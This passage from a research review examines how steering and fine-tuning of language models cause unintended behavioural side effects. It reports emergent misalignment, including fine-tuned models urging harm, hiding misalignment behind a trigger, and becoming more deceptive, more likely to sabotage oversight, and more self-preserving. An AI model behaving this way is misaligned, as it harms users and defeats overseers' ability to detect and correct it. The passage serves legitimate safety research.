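Even a carefully chosen steering strength can fail on new questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy. For each, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of three standard tests. When Raj repeated the tests with new questions, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still met both requirements. With an allowance of three points, 72.7% did. Chance probably explains some of the failures, because the lower end of the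 confidence interval had to stay within the allowance. Settings that passed could still damage abilities that the three tests did not cover.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues covered far more behaviours, 67 in all, including asking clarifying questions, using analogies and detecting harmful intent. They built a direction for each behaviour in three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a direction only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 directions in the three models respectively. They then measured the effect of each remaining direction on all 67 behaviours.

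For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths that left the text coherent. They picked five strengths in that range and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at every strength. The prompts covered six situations, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests, so that every behaviour had a chance to appear. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. In total, they generated about 128,000 answers per steered model.

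They calculated the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

effect = (average slope of j's score against α) × (width of the range of α)

If the score for behaviour j rises by 5 points per unit of α, and α runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the effect is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. This is the change from full suppression to full amplification, so the change from the unsteered model is about half as large. The effects form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

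Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of the possible pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the experiment could detect. Steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come just from disturbing the activations.

Some directions had much wider effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect on that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative when the researchers steered the model to explain policies more clearly.

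The scores depend on the judging model. A second judge from another company ranked answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but agreement with human ratings was much weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the study's standard of agreement for only four.

Many of the side effects follow a common pattern. Directions that made answers more elaborate raised initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together, and lowered brevity. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. To count how many patterns matter, Ong and colleagues used

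effective dimensions = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the amounts of variance that the separate patterns explain. Five equally strong patterns would give a value of 5. The matrices gave 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled their entries.

These two results come from different versions of the matrix. If one pattern explains 64% of the variance, the formula gives at most 1/0.64², or about 2.4. Ong and colleagues got the higher count after rescaling the columns so that the most sensitive behaviours would not dominate. Without rescaling, the count is about 2.3. In both versions, a few patterns account for most of the variance.

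The pattern does not appear to come mainly from the judge giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance, and differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the steering effects. Elaboration does not explain all the effects either, since about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the main pattern.

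The matrix doesn't show whether the main pattern comes from shared use or imprecise action. Many behaviours may depend on one feature for elaboration, or the prompts used to build the directions may have differed in elaboration as well as in the intended behaviour, which would have put some elaboration into many of the directions.

### Why comparing directions fails

A common way to anticipate side effects is to compare steering directions. If the directions for A and B are similar, steering A should also raise B. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for directions of length one is their dot product, the same quantity that determines interference between two features. It is symmetric:

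v_A · v_B = v_B · v_A

A forecast based on it must therefore be the same for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. The measured effects often differ. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough, possibly because a thorough answer has more room for caveats, while a model pushed towards caveats may answer less fully.

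These reversals are unlikely to be noise. Ong and colleagues had enough data to apply a stricter test to 182 of the opposite-sign pairs, and 174 passed.

Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, must get the sign of one effect wrong in every pair whose effects have opposite signs. But this can't be the main reason it predicts side effects poorly. If 26% of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure needs to get the sign wrong for only 13% of the effects. Cosine similarity did much worse than this limit would suggest. When Ong and colleagues used it to predict the effects of held-out behaviours, it explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of several modified versions explained 23%. The best version differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which one to use.

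Some developers compare a new steering direction only with the refusal direction, to see whether steering might weaken the model's safeguards. This check also failed, because directions more similar to the refusal direction did not raise refusal more than less similar ones did. Low similarity is therefore not evidence that a direction is safe.

A more basic problem is that later layers respond to only some parts of an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the second affects later layers. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet they push the output in opposite directions. The vectors (10, 1) and (0, 1) have a similarity of only 0.10 but the same effect.

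Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in two real models. They used two methods to build directions for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. The two directions for each trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects on the trait differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. The small differences are less surprising if neither direction had much effect. That may be true of sentiment in Llama, where the two directions were partly opposite but seemed to have the same effect.

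Other studies have found that similarity has some predictive value. In Raj's experiments, it predicted side effects between the seven behaviours significantly but only modestly. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, suggest what similarity leaves out. They studied how six models refuse different kinds of request, such as those involving copyright, sexual content or deception. They represented each kind by a plane in activation space instead of a single direction, removed that plane, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for refusing the other kinds.

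Planes that overlapped more tended to have larger effects on each other, but there were many exceptions both ways. Strong effects occurred mainly when two planes overlapped and the removed one was also close to the directions that track the final choice between refusing and complying. Two planes overlap each other equally, but one can be closer to those directions than the other. This may be why removing one kind of refusal could strongly affect another, while removing the second had little effect on the first.

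Kuli's speech model is the best case for cosine similarity. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were nearly as similar to one another as two directions for the same emotion built from different speakers. Sadness was clearly separate. When Kuli steered the model, only sadness came through reliably:

| Steered towards | Score for that emotion | Strongest other emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.65 | Happiness, 0.04 |
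| Happiness | 0.48 | Surprise, 0.28 |
| Anger | 0.18 | Happiness, 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | Happiness, 0.46 |

A developer could have predicted from the similarities between the directions that the model would confuse these three emotions, but not which emotion it would produce most. The direction for anger was most similar to that for surprise, yet steering towards anger mostly produced happiness. The effects were also asymmetric, since steering towards happiness produced almost no anger.

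In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) removed the similarity between the directions for five personality traits by making them perpendicular, but steering one trait still changed others.

### Forecasting with a map and probes

Ong and colleagues built their forecast around what happens to a steering direction inside the model. It has three steps:

1. Take the steering direction v_i at the layer where it would enter the model.
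2. Multiply it by a matrix W, which estimates how a change at that layer will look four to five layers later.
3. Take the dot product of the result with a probe r_j, a vector fitted to estimate the judge's score for behaviour j from the activations at the later layer.

The forecast is therefore

forecast effect of i on j = (W v_i) · r_j

The researchers fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, about 1% to 2% of the number they needed to measure the matrix.

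The forecast does not have to be symmetric, because each behaviour has one vector for changing it and another for detecting it. An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can produce opposite signs. Let the steering direction for thoroughness be (1, 0) and that for uncertainty disclosure (0.6, 0.8). Let their probes be (1, −2) and (1, 1), and suppose W leaves everything unchanged. The forecasts are:

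| Steered behaviour | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | −1.0 | +1.4 |

Steering with the thoroughness direction raises both thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure. Steering with the uncertainty disclosure direction raises uncertainty disclosure but lowers thoroughness. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6, whichever one is used for steering.

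Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on the 10% of pairs for which it predicted the largest effects. It gave the correct sign for 68% of these pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Even raw cosine similarity beats that baseline. In an appendix, the researchers report that it gave the correct sign for 66%, 75% and 67% of the tenth of pairs where it predicted the largest effects. On the same set of pairs, the forecast was slightly more accurate for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So although cosine similarity explains little of the variance, it is nearly as good as the forecast at predicting the sign of the effects it ranks as largest. However, it requires a working steering direction for each behaviour, whereas the forecast needs only a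 probe.

The forecast has a clearer advantage when it has to rank all the side effects of a direction, from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. These are the average rank correlations with the measured effects for directions that the researchers held out:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Best modified cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
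| Forecast with map and probes | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar direction | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The last row shows the correlation expected of a perfect forecast, given how well the measurements agree with one another. The actual forecast's correlation is far lower. Copying the effects of the most similar direction works better, but a developer can do this only after measuring many other directions.

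The correlations in the table also exclude behaviours whose probes were unreliable on ordinary text. When all 67 behaviours were included, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and on Gemma-3-4B the forecast did slightly worse than a rule that predicted each behaviour's average response regardless of steering direction.

The probes are the main weakness. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activations instead of the estimated one, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, hardly better than the forecast overall. When they refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other directions, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations contain much of the information needed to predict the side effects, but probes fitted to ordinary answers miss a lot of it. A likely reason is that steering produces activations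 unlike those in ordinary text.

The forecast is also poor at predicting the size of effects, which depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. If a developer had measured how sensitive each behaviour was to other directions and picked the five most sensitive, 42% to 54% of those picks would have been among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the five that the forecast ranked highest. A developer who can't measure every direction's effect on every behaviour might therefore do best to test the known sensitive behaviours first and use the forecast to guess which way each will move.

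### Predicting how far the effects of a feature spread

Developers can also steer with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a decoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation, so developers don't need to write contrasting prompts. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and it would help to know in advance which ones have few side effects.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added its direction at a fixed strength and counted how many features at a later layer changed noticeably. This count measures how widely the effect spreads. Duan also measured stability, meaning how consistently the feature changed the model's next-token scores from one text to another. The best single predictor differed between models:

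| Model | Best predictor | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding | Spread | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output | Spread | 0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | Crowding | Stability | −0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of encoder vector | Stability | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on output | Spread | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Length of decoder vector | Stability | 0.37 |

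Crowding is the average absolute similarity between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours. The direct effect on output is how much the direction would change the next-token scores if it skipped the remaining layers. The autoencoder uses the encoder vector to detect the feature. Combining many such predictors raised the correlation with spread to between 0.38 and 0.63.

Duan then used the predictors to choose features from a held-out set and steered them on new text. Features predicted to be clean spread less than those predicted to be messy, relative to the size of their effect on the output. The difference was 26% on Llama, 13% on GPT-2 and 4% on Gemma. Pythia showed no significant difference in spread, but its features predicted to be clean were more stable. Each group had only 25 to 32 features, and the GPT-2 difference in spread was not significant under the strictest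 correction for multiple tests.

The four models also had different kinds of autoencoder, so it is unclear whether the model or the autoencoder caused the best predictor to change. The autoencoder matters at least somewhat, because when Duan kept Llama but switched to an autoencoder with four times as many features, prediction still worked, but choosing features this way improved stability instead of reducing spread. A developer would probably have to refit the predictors for each new autoencoder.

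Duan counted changes in features but did not measure whether the model became less polite or more willing to refuse. A feature also may not have one fixed set of effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that the structured effects of a single feature usually point in several directions in the space of outputs. For features that seem to help the model copy or link items in a prompt, the direction varied with the prompt.

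Crowding also helps predict how easily a feature steers the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose features related to refusal and measured the lowest steering strength at which each raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2 models, features with more crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less strength, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55. The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared in the deepest layer tested in the smaller Gemma model. It partly reversed in Qwen3-8B, where crowded features were more likely to never produce the ten-point increase.

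The researchers attribute the Gemma result to interference, which adds to the effect of steering if the neighbouring features also promote refusal. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work. Duan's GPT-2 results suggest that steering a crowded feature disturbs more neighbours at a given strength, but steering it may also take less strength to produce the intended effect. At the strength a developer would use, the side effects could therefore be larger or smaller than those of steering an isolated feature.

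### Why spread is easier to predict than direction

Ong and colleagues' formula shows why a model's geometry can indicate how much a steering direction will change overall without indicating which behaviour will rise and which will fall. Suppose there are n probes of length one, spread evenly over all D dimensions of the later layer. The squared effects then add up to about

(n / D) × |W v|²

where |W v| is the length of the steering direction after the map. The total depends only on that length. Reversing the direction would turn every increase into a decrease and every decrease into an increase, but the total would stay the same. To predict an individual effect, a developer also needs to know where the probe for that behaviour points. Crowding has the same limitation, because it ignores the signs of the similarities and does not involve any particular behaviour.

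Real probes are not spread evenly, so length only roughly predicts the average size of a steering direction's side effects. When Ong and colleagues ranked directions by length, the rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. A ranking based on cosine similarities did about as well on Gemma-3-4B, slightly better on Gemma-3-12B, and worse on Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of this success may come from the choice of strengths. The researchers had used lower strengths for directions that easily made the text incoherent, and strength was correlated with both the predicted and the measured totals. After they adjusted for strength, the correlations for length fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the one for Gemma-3-4B was no longer significant. The adjustment may be too severe, because a direction that easily makes text incoherent probably has larger side effects.

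## How well can the spread of fine-tuning to other behaviours be predicted?

The side effects of fine-tuning are harder to trace than those of steering, because the developer chooses only the training examples. They can also be far more serious than longer answers.

### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the best-known case by accident, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they asked the resulting model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". It also gave harmful answers to many questions unrelated to programming (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment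 Is Alike*, 2026).

Matched control datasets did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect requires examples that imply malicious intent, and that it differs from the result of teaching a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

How far the misalignment spreads also depends on the prompt. In one experiment the researchers fine-tuned base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. When the prompt format presented the model as an assistant, it gave misaligned answers 58% of the time after training on insecure code and 3% of the time after training on secure code. When the format presented it as another user, the figures were 6% and 2%. The researchers could also make the misalignment appear only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a developer who tested the model without the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

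Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on either obviously or subtly wrong answers in fields other than code also made it broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight such fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

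Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, had a similar effect when wrong answers received high scores. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training strengthens something the model has already learned.

### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what that was, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, and narrowed the features down in three steps:

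1. They ran 44 test questions through the original model and the misaligned ones, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept about 1,000.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.
3. They read the passages that activated each of the ten features most.

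The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

They explain this as a case of shared use. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text to imitate many kinds of character. Imitating a bad character makes wrong car advice more likely, so training on wrong car advice strengthens the feature for that character. Other harmful behaviour that depends on the feature then increases too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first part of this account by showing that directions for character traits appear early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

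A single feature does not explain every change in behaviour, though. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for satire reduced its accuracy.

The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem that behavioural tests missed. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data, but the feature was already more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

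The researchers measured the feature in models they had already fine-tuned, so these results show early detection. A developer could check the feature partway through training and stop, but she couldn't use it to predict the spread before deciding to fine-tune.

The method also relied on knowing which misbehaviour to look for, since the researchers chose the feature using questions known to elicit misaligned answers. When they repeated the first step using only prompts from the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. They did not show that the second step would work without a known misbehaviour.

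### Do different bad datasets change the same components?

If emergent misalignment occurs because different behaviours share a component, disabling that component should protect a model against several bad datasets. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

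They first looked for weights that help the model produce the bad answers in one dataset. If L is the error in predicting those answers and w is a weight, setting w to zero changes the error by about

−w · ∂L/∂w

so a large positive value marks a weight that supports the bad answers. They excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, set the remaining ones to zero in the original model, and only then fine-tuned it.

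The altered models still learned to give bad advice on the topic of the training data, but they became less misaligned on other topics. In most cases this also worked when the researchers found the weights with one dataset and fine-tuned on another. Removing random weights did not help, and neither did removing the weights the model uses to comply with harmful requests.

This is good evidence that the misalignment from different datasets depends partly on the same weights. The narrow behaviour does not need those weights, since the model learned it without them, but training apparently uses them when they are available.

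Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same three topics. For each fine-tuned model, they built a direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, then ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations along that direction.

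Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be about 1 in 1,000. But the researchers built all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which could make the rankings more alike. They also don't report a ranking for a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so the same heads might rank highest after any fine-tuning.

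A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because it measured behaviour. The researchers replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output and counted misaligned answers:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
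| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, though each percentage comes from only nine questions with 16 answers each. The researchers also copied the outputs of the three heads that the models have in common from one fine-tuned model into another. This restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. All three models started from the same weights, so the experiment cannot show whether unrelated models would use corresponding heads.

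### How consistent is the effect?

Small differences in the training data can change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. As expected, the risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice no longer had much effect.

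The recovery depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed, but they reproduced the misalignment itself, and their clearest evidence is about recovery. That evidence is a reason to recheck other quick recoveries, such as the one Wang and colleagues achieved with 120 examples of secure code.

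In tests, a sudden turn in the direction in which the weights were changing, a proposed internal warning sign, did not reliably coincide with misaligned behaviour.

Even fine-tuning on good examples can cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. The upvoted answers may have weakened habits from the models' earlier safety training, since they can hardly have taught malice.

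Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, leaving out test questions on the topic of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer became misaligned. These are the average shifts for four of the models:

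| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but otherwise changed little. The formula makes this shift look large because the models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70%. A shift of 0.425 would raise a rate of 60% by 17 percentage points, to 77%.

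Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The fine-tuning method adjusts only some of a model's weights, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers it did not adjust the part that passes information between tokens. That may explain the result, and if so, a different method might still misalign the model. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

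For most datasets, the researchers also trained control models on good answers to the same questions. These models showed almost no shift, so the content of the bad answers was the main cause of the shift in this study.

Most earlier studies reported a single misalignment rate, often based on eight questions from Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate correlates well with the average shift in behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.84) but often does not show which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. On average across the eight models, the insecure-code data raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced a rate of zero on the eight questions, so a correct forecast of the rate could still miss the most important side effect.

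### A cross-effect matrix for 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared many ways of predicting individual side effects. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking, sycophancy and a tendency to claim sentience. They then tried to increase each trait with four methods:

- an instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation
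- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with another model's rating of the trait as the reward

The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base model it was made from, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, which left 240 combinations of trait, method and model. They excluded 24 of these because the intended trait barely changed. They measured all 24 traits before and after each intervention, on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation of the scores for individual questions. The results form a cross-effect matrix for each method and model.

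The average side effect was typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. Some side effects were worrying. Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

The table shows how well each predictor ranked the side effects of fine-tuning:

| Predictor | What a developer must do first | Rank correlation |
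|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | Fine-tune other models on the same data | 0.71 |
| System prompt on the same model | Write an instruction and test the model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | Fine-tune the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | Train the model another way | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | Describe the experiment | About 0.35 |
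| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | Fine-tune the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | Match each trait to a human one | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | Ask the model | 0.24 |
| The reverse side effect | Fine-tune on the other trait | 0.18 |

Even a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half the variance in the rankings. The system prompt may be the most practical predictor because it needs no training, but the researchers could test it on only two of the models.

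Random interference between features is probably not the main cause of the side effects, because it should differ from model to model, and the models' side effects were similar. The two Qwen models are closely related, but their similarity doesn't explain all the agreement. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69, so even if the two Qwen models had agreed perfectly, Nemotron's average correlation with them would have been about 0.53.

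Either shared use or imprecise action would explain this agreement. All three models learned from the same examples, so they may also have learned the tone, length and degree of caution of answers written to show cooperation. Hunter and colleagues removed questions that clearly involved several traits, but they acknowledge that their examples never isolate a single trait. In a separate experiment, models fine-tuned on another model's ordinary answers shifted towards that model's traits, strongly in two of three cases.

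### Changes that any fine-tuning causes

The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits predicts side effects as well as the system prompt does, although it does not depend on which trait the developer is training. Hunter and colleagues call this average effect "drift". On average, fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B claim sentience more (+0.72), comply with more harmful requests (+0.56) and show less care for the user (−0.99).

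Across the 24 traits, the drift of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to undo some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. This could also be why fine-tuning on upvoted chemistry answers caused some misalignment.

Drift makes surprising side effects harder to interpret. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model more compliant with harmful requests, cooperation may account for only part of the 0.84 increase. A developer could estimate the rest by fine-tuning on neutral examples first. This would probably underestimate it, because neutral examples raised harmful compliance in Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.15.

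The spillover remaining after allowing for drift has some structure. When the researchers pooled all four methods and subtracted each method's average effect, three groups of traits accounted for about half the variance, and the same groups appeared in all three models. One group combines narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy. Another contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness. The third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

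These groups resemble human personality traits, but predictions based on people can be badly wrong. Cooperative people tend to be kind, yet fine-tuning on cooperation made the models less agreeable, less caring and more punitive.

### Is the coupling equal in both directions?

The gradient calculation for a small training step implies that training behaviour A should change behaviour B as much as training B changes A. If this held in practice, a developer could fine-tune a test copy of a model to seek power, see which harmless traits changed, and learn which kinds of harmless training might make the model seek power.

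For fine-tuning, the effect that training on one trait had on another was a poor predictor of the reverse effect, with a correlation of 0.18. For example, training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56, and only results from other models predicted its side effects better.

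The calculation assumes that each training step raises the score the researcher measures, so it may fit reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues used the same kind of rating as both the reward and the test. Fine-tuning makes 50 particular answers more likely, including aspects of them unrelated to the trait.

Drift can also make the effects unequal even if the coupling between two traits is the same in both directions. Let c be the coupling, and let d_A and d_B be the drift in each trait. Then

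effect of training A on B = c + d_B

effect of training B on A = c + d_A

Suppose risk-taking and care for the user are coupled, so that training either one raises the other by 0.2. Suppose also that any fine-tuning lowers care by 1.0 but has no such effect on risk-taking. Training risk-taking would then lower care by 0.8, while training care would raise risk-taking by 0.2. The two effects have opposite signs even though the coupling is the same in both directions.

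Some of the asymmetry may come from the units, because the researchers divided each trait's change by that trait's standard deviation. This can change the relative size of two effects but not their signs. Adam, a common training method, and the large number of training steps could cause further differences. Each combination was run only once, so chance will also have lowered the correlations.

### Forecasts from the training data

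Claude's forecasts in that study relied on descriptions of the traits and the tests. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, gave their forecasters examples from the training data and asked the narrower question of whether a given dataset would make a given model noticeably worse in a given respect. They covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. They counted a failure only if the model chose bad answers to multiple-choice questions significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

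The forecasters' test set had 426 cases, which combined new datasets with the five most capable models. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that only read examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

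A combined method did much better, at 0.80. It uses four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments
- how strongly the data push towards this failure, as rated by a language model that has examined them
- how broadly the data push towards bad behaviour, which is the highest such rating for any of the failures
- how often the model chose bad answers before fine-tuning

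A simple regression, fitted to experiments on weaker models, turns these into a probability. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.173 for always forecasting the overall frequency of 22%.

The rating for breadth contributed more to the prediction than the rating for the specific failure, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared. As with steering, it seems easier to predict how far the effects will spread than which behaviours will change.

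Chen and colleagues also had language models make forecasts using the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data. These forecasts were less accurate than those from the combined method, whereas Hunter and colleagues found other models to be the best guide. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A ranking of side effects can carry over from one model to another even if the models differ in whether each effect is large enough to count as a failure.

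Researchers can also partly predict which questions will reveal the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations for each test question before fine-tuning, and used them to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance between questions. However, they had to fit the method to the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions, so a developer could use it to choose further tests but not to decide whether to fine-tune.

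The combined method works before training, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on datasets of 1,000 examples and on kinds of failure they had listed in advance. Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove risky examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

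## Can one model describe both kinds of spillover?

Drugs act through receptors and steering acts through directions, but one formula can describe the side effects of both. Let a_ik be how strongly intervention i acts on component k, and let s_kj be how sensitive behaviour j is to that component. Then

effect of i on j = Σ a_ik · s_kj

where the sum runs over all the components k, which might be receptors in a brain or features in a network.

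In this formula, imprecise action means that a_ik is nonzero for some components besides the intended one, and shared use means that the intended component's s_kj is nonzero for several behaviours.

### Two forecasts with the same form

The antipsychotic score of Elmore and colleagues and the steering forecast of Ong and colleagues are both sums of this kind:

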